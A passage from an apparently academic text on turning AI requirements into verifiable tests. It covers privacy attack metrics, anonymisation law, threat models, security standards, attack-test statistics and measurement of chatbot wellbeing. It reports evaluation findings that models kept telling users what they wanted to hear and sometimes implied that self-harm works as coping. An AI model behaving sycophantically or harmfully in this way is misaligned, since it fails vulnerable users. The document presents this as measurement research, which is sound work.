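Even with well-matched data, the AUC is a poor measure of the danger to individuals. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argue that accuracy and AUC can both mislead. Their position paper mainly compares four earlier studies, but simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though ten people have lost their privacy.

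An attack's accuracy in a test can also overstate the privacy risk. Suppose an attack correctly flags 70% of members and wrongly flags 30% of non-members. It is right 70% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 1 in 1,000 of the people an attacker targets is a member, more than 99% of the people the attack flags will be non-members.

A better requirement would limit how many members an attack can find while making very few false accusations, such as one per 1,000 non-members. The definition of differential privacy leads to a limit of this kind. If S is the set of results that would make the attacker guess "member", then:

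share of members found ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged + δ

If a developer's claim of ε = 1 with a negligible δ is true, an attack with a false-accusation rate of 0.1% should find no more than about 0.27% of members. Suppose a tester who chose at random which records went into the training data finds 5% of members at the same false-accusation rate. Then e^ε would have to be at least 50, so ε would have to be at least 3.9. If the sample was large enough to rule out luck, the claim is false. Finding only 0.2% would not confirm the claim, because a better attack might find more.

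### Singling out and k-anonymity

The law does not describe privacy in terms of ε or AUC. Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, says that anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, "such as singling out". Cohen and Nissim tried to define "singling out" mathematically, so that someone could prove a technique inadequate.

They begin with an attacker who sees only what an organisation has released. The attacker writes a description and succeeds if it fits exactly one person in the original data. But a ban on all such successes would be impossible to meet, because an attacker can succeed by luck. Suppose the data covers 365 randomly chosen people. The description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of:

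365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

The attacker can do this without any release. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success with the success expected by chance for an equally narrow description. A description that fits one person in 10 million will fit exactly one of the 365 by chance about once in 27,000 tries. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time with such descriptions must be learning something from the release. A technique fails their test if it lets an attacker do much better than chance with very narrow descriptions.

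One technique that fails is k-anonymity, a common way of preparing tables for release. The organisation makes the details less precise until every person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. For example, with k = 5, a hospital might release a group of five rows that all read "woman, born in 1981, north of the city, asthma". The attacker takes this description and adds "birthday between 1 January and 14 March", which covers a fifth of the year. The hospital's original records contain exact birthdays, so the longer description fits exactly one of the five women with a probability of:

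5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 ≈ 41%

For larger groups the figure falls towards 37%. That is no better than the 15 March guess, but the description is now so narrow that it would almost never fit exactly one person by chance, and most of that narrowing comes from the group in the release.

Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents this kind of attack. Their results conflict with official EU guidance from 2014, which said that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not" leave such a risk. They also show that two releases can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In one contrived example, the first release is a secret key hidden in the data and the second is a person's record encrypted with that key. This is a good reason to write privacy requirements for everything a project releases, taken together, rather than for each file separately.

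Passing the test is necessary for anonymity but not sufficient, because it covers only randomly sampled data and an attacker with no other information. The finding that k-anonymity fails is also legally disputable, because a regulator might not regard the woman in the asthma example as identified. The attacker does not learn her name and can't tell whether the description worked.

### When a model counts as anonymous

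The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer has a strong reason to call a model anonymous. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models said that a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

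The 2026 guidelines cover anonymisation in general and update the 2014 guidance. They are a draft, which the EDPB opened for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
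- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. Such a conclusion is about one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data instead of on general knowledge.

Data that meets all three criteria can safely be treated as anonymous. If it fails one, further analysis is needed to decide whether it is anonymous.

No Record Isolation is easy to check in a table, since software can look for unique rows. It is less demanding than Cohen and Nissim's test, because the five identical asthma rows would meet the No Record Isolation criterion. For an AI model, the third criterion, No Inference, probably matters most. The EDPB says someone might prompt a model with facts about a person to obtain new information about them, which would violate this criterion if the result was specific and meaningful.

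The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by comparing two versions of the anonymised data, one made with that person's records and one without. If the conclusion follows only from the first version, it depends on those records. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing any one person's records can change the result. Without a proof of differential privacy, a developer might have to retrain a model without a person's records to make the comparison, which would be very expensive for a large model and impractical to repeat for each person.

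Under this comparison, the EDPB does not treat a conclusion drawn about someone from a general pattern as a breach of anonymity. In one of its examples, a bank's anonymised loan records reveal that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and the bank uses this pattern to judge a new applicant who was never in the records. The conclusion may harm the applicant, but the loan records can still be anonymous. A team that wants to protect people from such conclusions needs a separate requirement, perhaps about fairness.

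"Insignificant" has no number attached, so two competent testers could disagree about whether a model passes. The EDPB does narrow the question in several ways. It says that:

- a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a good average is not enough
- an attack counts only if the attacker can be confident enough in the result to treat someone differently because of it
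- the answer can depend on who holds the data, because a hospital may be able to identify patients whom a research institute can't
- organisations should reassess the risk periodically, since attacks improve and more data becomes available

The first two points are reasons to limit how many members an attack finds at a very low false-accusation rate, rather than to limit its AUC. For the loan system, a team could require that "no attack on an agreed list finds more than 0.3% of past applicants while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other people". A tester can verify this, although the team would still need legal advice on whether a model that passes is anonymous.

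The third point means that judging anonymity requires considering who might attack. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among the possible attackers, and warns organisations not to assume that someone lacks the motivation to identify people. In another of its examples, a media company plans to share data with a public authority that can't identify anyone in it. But criminals could intercept the data, break into the company's poorly protected servers and combine the intercepted data with what they find there. The company decides to improve its network security before testing the anonymity of the data again.

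### Why "secure" needs a threat model

"The system shall be secure" is not verifiable, because every system is secure against some attackers and insecure against others. A locked office keeps out a passer-by but not an employee with a key. A threat model specifies the possible attackers, their access and means, and what the team must protect. A tester can then try what those attackers would do.

CyBOK, a reference work on cyber security, classifies attacks on AI by what the attacker knows and when the attack happens. Some attackers know the model's design, its internal parameters and part of its training data. Others know none of this and can only send inputs and study the outputs, and many are in between. An attack may happen during training or after people have started using the model.

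Three threat models for the loan system would lead to very different tests:

| Attacker | Access | What the lender must protect | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Can submit applications and see the decisions | Whether a particular person is in the training data | Try membership inference using only the decisions |
| A company that supplies data | Can add false records to the training data | Correct loan decisions | Add false records to a copy of the data, retrain the model and compare its decisions |
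| An employee of the lender | Can log in to the customer database | Applicants' incomes and debts | Try to open records that the employee's job does not require |

The system could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. It could also pass the first only because the tester knew too little about the model's design. If the lender's defence depends on keeping that design secret, a leak would remove it. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers have questioned this approach, known as security through obscurity. A stricter test would give the tester the design from the start.

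A threat model can omit important attacks. If the lender's threat model leaves out its data supplier, the lender will not test for false records. Reviewers can verify that a threat model exists and covers a list of known attacks, but not that it includes every attack that matters.

### Lists of security controls

Teams can start with the recent *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. The current stable version is 1.0, and version 1.01 is in progress. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects such as training data, access control and AI agents. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in live use. Level 3 is for systems that need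 protection against sophisticated attacks, such as systems in critical infrastructure.

OWASP says that it excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance", so that an assessor can check each requirement by testing, inspection or audit. One requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the digital keys that an AI agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. An assessor can easily check this requirement from a written schedule and a log. But it sets no maximum interval between key changes, so the team still has to choose one. As worded, even a schedule that changed the keys every ten years would seem to satisfy the requirement.

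ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is not meant for academics who build systems purely for research and never deploy them, so it would not suit some projects like those at CSIRO.

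ETSI's provisions vary widely in how easily someone can check them:

| What ETSI requires, in brief | How someone could check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish cryptographic hashes of model components shared with others | Recalculate the hash and compare | Whether the original component was safe |
| Publish a clear way to report security weaknesses | Look for the policy and send a test report | Whether the developer fixes what people report |
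| Test every released model as part of a security assessment | Read the test records | Whether the tests were any good |
| Design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" | The wording alone does not settle this | Which attacks, and how often one may succeed |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so a customer who gets the same code as the developer can be confident that nobody altered the model on the way. The check gives a very clear pass or fail, but the codes will still match if an attacker put false records into the training data before the developer calculated the hash.

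The last provision in the table is no more verifiable than "the system shall be secure" until a team supplies a threat model. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and says their threat models should address data poisoning (adding harmful training data), model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data from outputs) and membership inference. It refers to a separate guide for assessing whether a system conforms. It also concedes that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after a team adds controls.

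These lists are most useful for preventing known mistakes, and they are relatively easy to check because an assessor can inspect access rights, logs and hashes without inventing an attack. But this inspection only confirms that the controls exist, so the team also needs attack tests to show whether each control works and whether the controls are enough in combination.

### Attack tests and the rule of three

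In an attack test, people or programs try to make the system do something it should not, such as reveal another customer's data. One success proves that a weakness exists, but if 300 attempts all fail, the system may be secure or the testers may have been unlucky.

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance equal to 5%:

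(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

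If even one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%.

A 1% bound may not be strict enough, because attackers can try more than once. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 is almost certain to. If the lender wants at most a 5% chance that anyone succeeds in 1,000 attempts, the success rate must be no higher than about 0.005%, and the testers would need about 58,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to support that claim.

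Limiting the number of attempts can be easier than proving that each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. ETSI suggests restricting how often outsiders can query a model. If each account could make only ten attempts before a person reviewed it, an attacker with one account and a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 10% chance of getting through. The lender would also have to stop the attacker from opening hundreds of accounts.

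The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the testers think of 30 attacks and write ten versions of each. If the versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is nearer 10% than 1%. A report that gives only the total number of attempts can therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence. The requirement should specify how many distinct kinds of attack the testers must try, and the testers need a reliable way to recognise a successful attack.

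### Why attackers who adapt weaken the result

The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, and a real attacker does not pick attacks at random from the testers' list. An adaptive attacker studies how the system responds, adjusts the next attempt and concentrates on whatever seems weakest.

For example, suppose that a weakness in the loan system appears in only 1 of every 10,000 inputs of the kind the testers use. They would have a 97% chance of missing it in 300 attempts. If they missed it, they could use the rule of three to estimate, correctly, that such inputs succeed less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can use the same input repeatedly, with a success rate that might be close to 100%, and other people could copy the method. The testers' estimate applies only to inputs chosen without knowledge of the weakness.

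Running more attempts of the same kind helps only a little. It is usually better to let the testers adapt by telling them how the defences work and giving them time to learn from each failure. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. However, the result no longer gives a simple success rate, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. At most, the testers can report that people with certain skills and access tried for a certain time and did not break in.

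A team can still write a verifiable process requirement. For the loan system, it could read "Before each major release, two independent testers who have the source code and an ordinary employee's login spend 20 working days trying to read applicants' records. The lender does not release the system until it has fixed every weakness that exposes a record and the testers have tried again." An inspector can check from contracts, reports and release dates whether the lender complied. The number of days is a judgement of how much effort a likely attacker would make, and the lender should revise it if attacks come to take less time or money. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, so a number of days that was realistic one year may be too small the next.

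The limit that ε and δ set in differential privacy provably holds for every way of analysing a result, including methods that nobody has invented yet, so an attacker cannot exceed it by adapting. Few security requirements for a whole system come with a comparable proof. The employee in the loan example could misuse a password, trick a colleague or find a mistake in software that the lender did not write, and no single formula covers all three.

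## Wellbeing requirements and their measures

Wellbeing has no mathematical definition like the one for differential privacy, so nobody can prove that a system improves it. Researchers and companies rely on two kinds of evidence. Output tests measure the quality of what a system produces, such as a chatbot's reply to someone in distress. Outcome studies follow the people who use a system, or the places it affects, to see what changes. A company can run thousands of output tests in a day, while an outcome study may take months. The wellbeing results that AI companies publish with new models come mostly from output tests.

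### Individual, social and environmental wellbeing

The Australian principle covers individuals, society and the environment in one sentence, but a team needs separate measures for them.

| Wellbeing | What it concerns | Possible indicator | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person's health, mood or sense of purpose | Score on a depression questionnaire | Scores change for many reasons besides the system |
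| Social | Relationships, communities and institutions | Hours a week that people spend with friends | A gain for one group can be a loss for another |
| Environmental | Air, water, land and wildlife | Nitrate in a stream | Effects are slow and depend on the weather |

One project can involve several kinds of wellbeing requirement. Sanderson and colleagues describe CSIRO work that helped Indigenous people collect information about dangerous areas of their land and stay connected to it from a distance. A count of injuries could measure part of that benefit, but only the communities could say whether their connection to the land had become stronger. Their representatives also told the project team that "we have to benefit from the process, not just the outcome". A team could turn that into a process requirement, for example by agreeing to train a certain number of community members to run the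 system.

Some measures can also improve while others get worse. A companion chatbot might improve a lonely person's mood while they see their friends less often, and the data centre that runs it uses electricity and water. A single wellbeing score would hide these differences.

Some objections are about whether to build a system at all rather than about its measurable effects, so indicators cannot settle them. For example, two CSIRO participants had concerns about applications such as facial recognition, and one said that "everybody has a comfort line".

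### IEEE 7010's impact assessment

IEEE 7010 is the most direct attempt to give AI developers a method for measuring wellbeing. IEEE issued it in 2020 as a "recommended practice", a category that is stricter than a guide but less strict than a full standard. Four members of the group that wrote it describe five activities in *IEEE 7010*:

1. **Analyse the system and consult people.** The organisation works out what the system is for, who might use it (including people it did not intend to serve), who else it might affect, and how. It then interviews those people. A company that makes school software, for instance, should talk to pupils, teachers and parents.
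2. **Choose indicators.** The organisation builds a "dashboard" of indicators. For each one, it records the source, the reason for choosing it and any changes it made.
3. **Collect data.** It measures the indicators before people start using the system and again over time. It does this for users, for others the system affects, and for a statistically similar population.
4. **Analyse the data and improve the system.** It looks for changes over time and differences between the groups.
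5. **Repeat.** It revises both the system and the assessment.

The indicators cover twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. The standard's sample indicators come from established wellbeing surveys and similar tools.

Schiff and colleagues give the example of a developer who identifies the environment as a concern and air pollution as a specific possible impact. Suppose that the developer's system plans routes for delivery vans. Along those routes, nitrogen dioxide falls from 40 to 36 micrograms per cubic metre in a year, which looks like a success. But on similar streets without the vans, it falls from 40 to 35 because people are replacing old cars. The estimated effect of the system is:

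(36 − 40) − (35 − 40) = +1

The new routes may therefore have made the air slightly worse. This calculation assumes that, without the system, pollution would have changed equally on both sets of streets, and the developer has to defend that assumption.

As the paper describes it, IEEE 7010 sets no pass mark. An organisation could complete all five activities, find that wellbeing had fallen, and still follow the recommended practice as long as it used the finding to improve the system. An auditor could verify that the assessment took place, but not that the system benefited anyone.

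A team can add its own pass mark, but it should choose the indicator and the pass mark before it sees the data. If it tracks twelve independent indicators and the system affects none of them, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A team that chose its indicator afterwards could report whichever one had improved.

The method also has practical difficulties. Many wellbeing indicators describe whole countries, so they would not show the effect of a product with a few thousand users. Organisations may adapt them, but the research supporting a survey question no longer applies once the question is reworded. Some of the data, such as users' health or facial expressions, is sensitive enough to create a privacy problem. The paper acknowledges that attributing a change to a particular system is hard, and it had no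 case studies to report when it was published in 2020.

### How OpenAI grades replies to people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results in three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance. Signs of emotional reliance include an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

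OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies in these areas. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. An automated evaluation then scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Area | August 2025 model: replies that complied | October 2025 model: replies that complied | Clinicians' finding: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Replies in the clinicians' comparison |
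|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer | 507 |

A score of 92% on 1,000 conversations has a sampling margin of error of less than 2 points. The definition of a good reply is a larger source of doubt. OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model learned OpenAI's definition, not that the definition is right. The clinicians provide a partial check, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

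The pass rates also do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies so that the test would remain hard enough to show progress. According to its GPT-5.1 system card, these are typically very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from earlier models. OpenAI contrasts this test with "online" measurements, which estimate how often problems occur in real use and can detect changes in how people use the product.

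OpenAI estimated that undesired replies in real use had fallen by 65% in the mental health and self-harm areas and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave only these relative changes, which do not show how common such replies still were. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

Such estimates also depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At rates this low, most flags could be false alarms, as with membership inference attacks on a rare group. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. A small change in the detector could alter the reported rate as much as a change in the model.

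A problem that affects a small share of users can still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

### How scores depend on the test

Anthropic tested its Claude models on suicide and self-harm in three ways and published the results for its 4.5 models, which it released in late 2025. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

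| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Behaviour over a whole simulated conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation in which an older model may have replied badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 look almost equally good on single messages, but over whole conversations the failure rate falls from 44% for Opus 4.1 to 14% for Opus 4.5. A requirement that covered only single messages would have missed most of this difference.

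Anthropic also tested whether its models would stop telling people what they wanted to hear in conversations where they had already been doing so. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and users sometimes found the pushback excessive. Both warmth and pushback can be good for users, so a wellbeing requirement has to state how much of one the team will give up for the other.

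Results can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in which another Claude model played a user at risk of suicide or self-harm. A conversation counted as a pass only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. It passed 60% of conversations (±14 points) without a system prompt and 94% (±7) with the one that Anthropic uses in its consumer app. If the requirement were 90%, the model would fail without the system prompt and pass with it. Other companies that build products on the model do not get the consumer app's instructions automatically, so Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

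The margins of error are wide, probably because the test was small. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, both are consistent with a sample of about 45 independent conversations. With so few, Anthropic could not reliably distinguish Fable 5.1's 60% from the 54% that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, scored on the same test.

Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged it and directed the person to human support. A pass rate does not show this fault. Anthropic partly corrected it by changing the system prompt before launch.

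A newer model can also do worse than an older one. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them through the system prompt. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested.

OpenAI's more recent tests have a similar limit. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", or how often the model's responses and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test data. It also ran separate tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories. For these users, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute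 for real relationships.

A verifiable output requirement for a chatbot would have to specify the details that changed these scores. For example, it might read, "The consumer app, with its live system prompt, responds appropriately throughout at least 95% of 500 simulated conversations about self-harm. Clinicians who did not help train the model write the scenarios and the grading rules. The app refuses at most 1% of 500 harmless questions on the same subject." The limit on refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing to discuss self-harm at all.

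### Independent tests

Companies choose which of their results to publish, so outside tests are valuable. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research group, published an evaluation of 77 model variants from several companies. The evaluation simulated over 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant, with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and assessed 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes did poorly in less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

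OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the versions outside testers usually use. The Fable 5.1 results show why that access is important.

Other tests cover wellbeing more broadly. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, including relationships, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100. The overall score is a geometric mean of the dimension scores, so a high score on one dimension cannot fully make up for a low score on another. A model that gives excellent health advice can therefore lose marks over spirituality.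 Some people would want that and others would object, and readers cannot tell from the overall score which view of wellbeing it depends on.

Simulated conversations may also differ from real ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety evaluations of mental health AI use small, simulated test sets with "an unknown relationship" to the language of real users. They repeated four published safety tests and examined 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot and so has an interest in how people judge such products. Their concern is still reasonable, since a person in distress may write less clearly than a model simulating one.

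### Trials that measure users

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot changes how people feel, because researchers assign participants to different versions at random.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | 70 students with symptoms of depression or anxiety | An e-book about depression | 2 weeks |
| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | A waiting list | 4 weeks, with a follow-up at 8 |
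| ChatGPT (2025) | 981 adults | Text or one of two voices, and different kinds of topic | 4 weeks |

Woebot delivered scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations more than the e-book did, a moderate effect. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot, a generative AI system, for therapy. After four weeks, participants with depression had improved by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points on the waiting list. The effects were about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression and for anxiety, and somewhat smaller for eating problems. These are large effects, but a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it know they are getting no help. Staff also monitored the conversations, which would be hard with millions of users.

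In the ChatGPT trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied ordinary use rather than treatment. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to become less dependent. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text.

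The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, depended on it more, and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

The null result on the engaging voice does not rule out a small effect. With three groups of about 327 people, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations and is less likely to detect smaller ones. Adjusting for people's initial loneliness can raise these chances. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be barely noticeable in one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users, and detecting it would take about 6,300 people in each group.

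None of these trials tested whether a model whose replies get better grades leaves its users better off. The evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Transluce did not test this either, because they grade replies and do not follow users afterwards. A link between grades and users' wellbeing is plausible for the worst failures, since a model that gives a suicidal person instructions for suicide is clearly dangerous. The link is less certain for finer distinctions. For example, graders might approve of a reply that recommends a helpline, while the person reads it as a rejection and tells nobody else.

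A company could test the link between a model's replies and users' wellbeing when it introduces a new model. It could give the model first to a random half of the users who agreed to take part, then ask both halves about loneliness and distress some months later. The other half need not wait longer for the new model than they would in a gradual launch, but the company would need a plan for participants who reported being at risk. Until someone runs such a test, a requirement on replies is best treated as a safety requirement, not as evidence that users' wellbeing has improved.

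### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A company can also turn wellbeing into a number and build its product around that number. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank News Feed posts differently to encourage "meaningful social interactions". He gave wellbeing as a reason, saying research suggested that connecting with others was good for people but passively reading or watching might not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

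Facebook scored these interactions with a formula that did not account for whether they left anyone feeling better. The *Wall Street Journal* described the scoring in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with four long, angry comments would score 120.

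Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. According to the same documents, a political party in Poland said its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, replied that people will find ways to exploit any such system and that the company had a team to find and reduce the problems. A spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* later reported that Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content after the change and were no less active.

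The documents are good evidence that the score rewarded some angry exchanges, but they don't establish the overall effect on wellbeing. Establishing that would require comparing similar people under the old and new rankings. A trial by economists led by Hunt Allcott comes closer to measuring the original aim. In late 2018, when the new ranking was in use, they paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to those who stayed. This small effect doesn't show whether the new ranking was better or worse than the old one, but it suggests that the new ranking had not made Facebook good for its average user.

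Comments were a tempting measure because Facebook could count them instantly for every post. It could have kept using them to rank posts but judged the ranking change by a separate outcome, such as users' answers to a wellbeing survey, and committed to reversing the change if that outcome missed a set threshold.

### Rewriting the grass-yield objective

The grass-yield project needs both an output requirement and an outcome requirement because even a perfect forecast doesn't guarantee an environmental benefit. Suppose again that the team hopes for less fertiliser washing into streams. The numbers and dates below are illustrative.

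| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Output | In the 2027 season, forecasts made six weeks before cutting differ from the measured yield by at most 15% on average, across at least 200 fields that the team did not use to train the model. |
| Outcome | From 2027 to 2029, average nitrate falls by at least 5 percentage points more in streams on farms that receive forecasts than in comparison streams. |
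| Baseline | The team measures nitrate in every stream throughout 2027, before any farmer receives a forecast. |
| Comparison group | The team selects 140 streams with separate catchments (the land that drains into them). It chooses half at random, and farmers there receive forecasts from 2028. The others receive them after the review. |
| Review | On 31 March 2030 the project leader publishes the result. If the project misses the target, the organisation stops describing it as environmentally beneficial until new evidence supports the claim. |

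Suppose nitrate averages 5.0 milligrams per litre in both groups in 2027. By 2029 it has fallen to 4.2 on farms with forecasts, a drop of 16%, and to 4.6 on the others, a drop of 8%. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the project passes. Without the comparison group, the team would have credited the forecasts with the whole 16%.

The number of streams matters because nitrate varies with rainfall and soil. If the change in individual streams has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then with 70 streams in each group, forecasts with no effect would pass by luck about 2% of the time, and forecasts with a true effect of 10 points would fail about as often. With only 20 streams in each group, both rates would be about 15%.

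Monitoring 140 streams for three years might cost more than the forecasting project, in which case the requirement would not be verifiable at a reasonable cost. The team could instead measure how much fertiliser farmers spread per hectare, which would be much cheaper. It would then have to assume that spreading less fertiliser leads to cleaner streams, and it should describe the result as a reduction in fertiliser use.

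Passing would leave several things unverified. Lower nitrate does not prove that fish or plants have recovered, and two seasons of forecasts cannot show that the improvement will last or that it would occur in a region with different soil. Farmers might also use the money they save to keep more cattle, which would raise methane emissions that nobody in the project is measuring. The project leader would have to confirm at the start that cleaner streams were the benefit the team intended.

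## What specialists, domain experts and lawyers can verify

A software engineer can compare forecasts of grass yield with measured yields, but needs someone else to judge whether a stream sample is sound or whether a loan refusal notice satisfies the law.

In one example from the CSIRO interviews, a team asked its privacy officer to confirm a concern about personally identifiable information and then had to tell the client. Sanderson and colleagues report that some clients had not known about the privacy requirements. The interviewee who described the example said the team had to manage the client's expectations about the extra work privacy involved.

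Three other interviewees said that approval from a human research ethics committee was important for confirming what they had to do when working with sensitive data. Sanderson and colleagues point out that these committees typically review only research that directly involves people. A drone survey of farmland might fall outside their scope, even if the drone accidentally filmed passers-by.

There is less evidence on lawyers. The 2022 paper says that developers may seek legal advice to confirm that a system follows the rules in its field. The longer paper, apparently reporting the same interviewee, says that developers rely on domain experts for this. Neither paper quotes the interviewee. The difference matters because an experienced loan officer knows how lenders usually apply a rule, but a lawyer can better judge whether that practice is legal.

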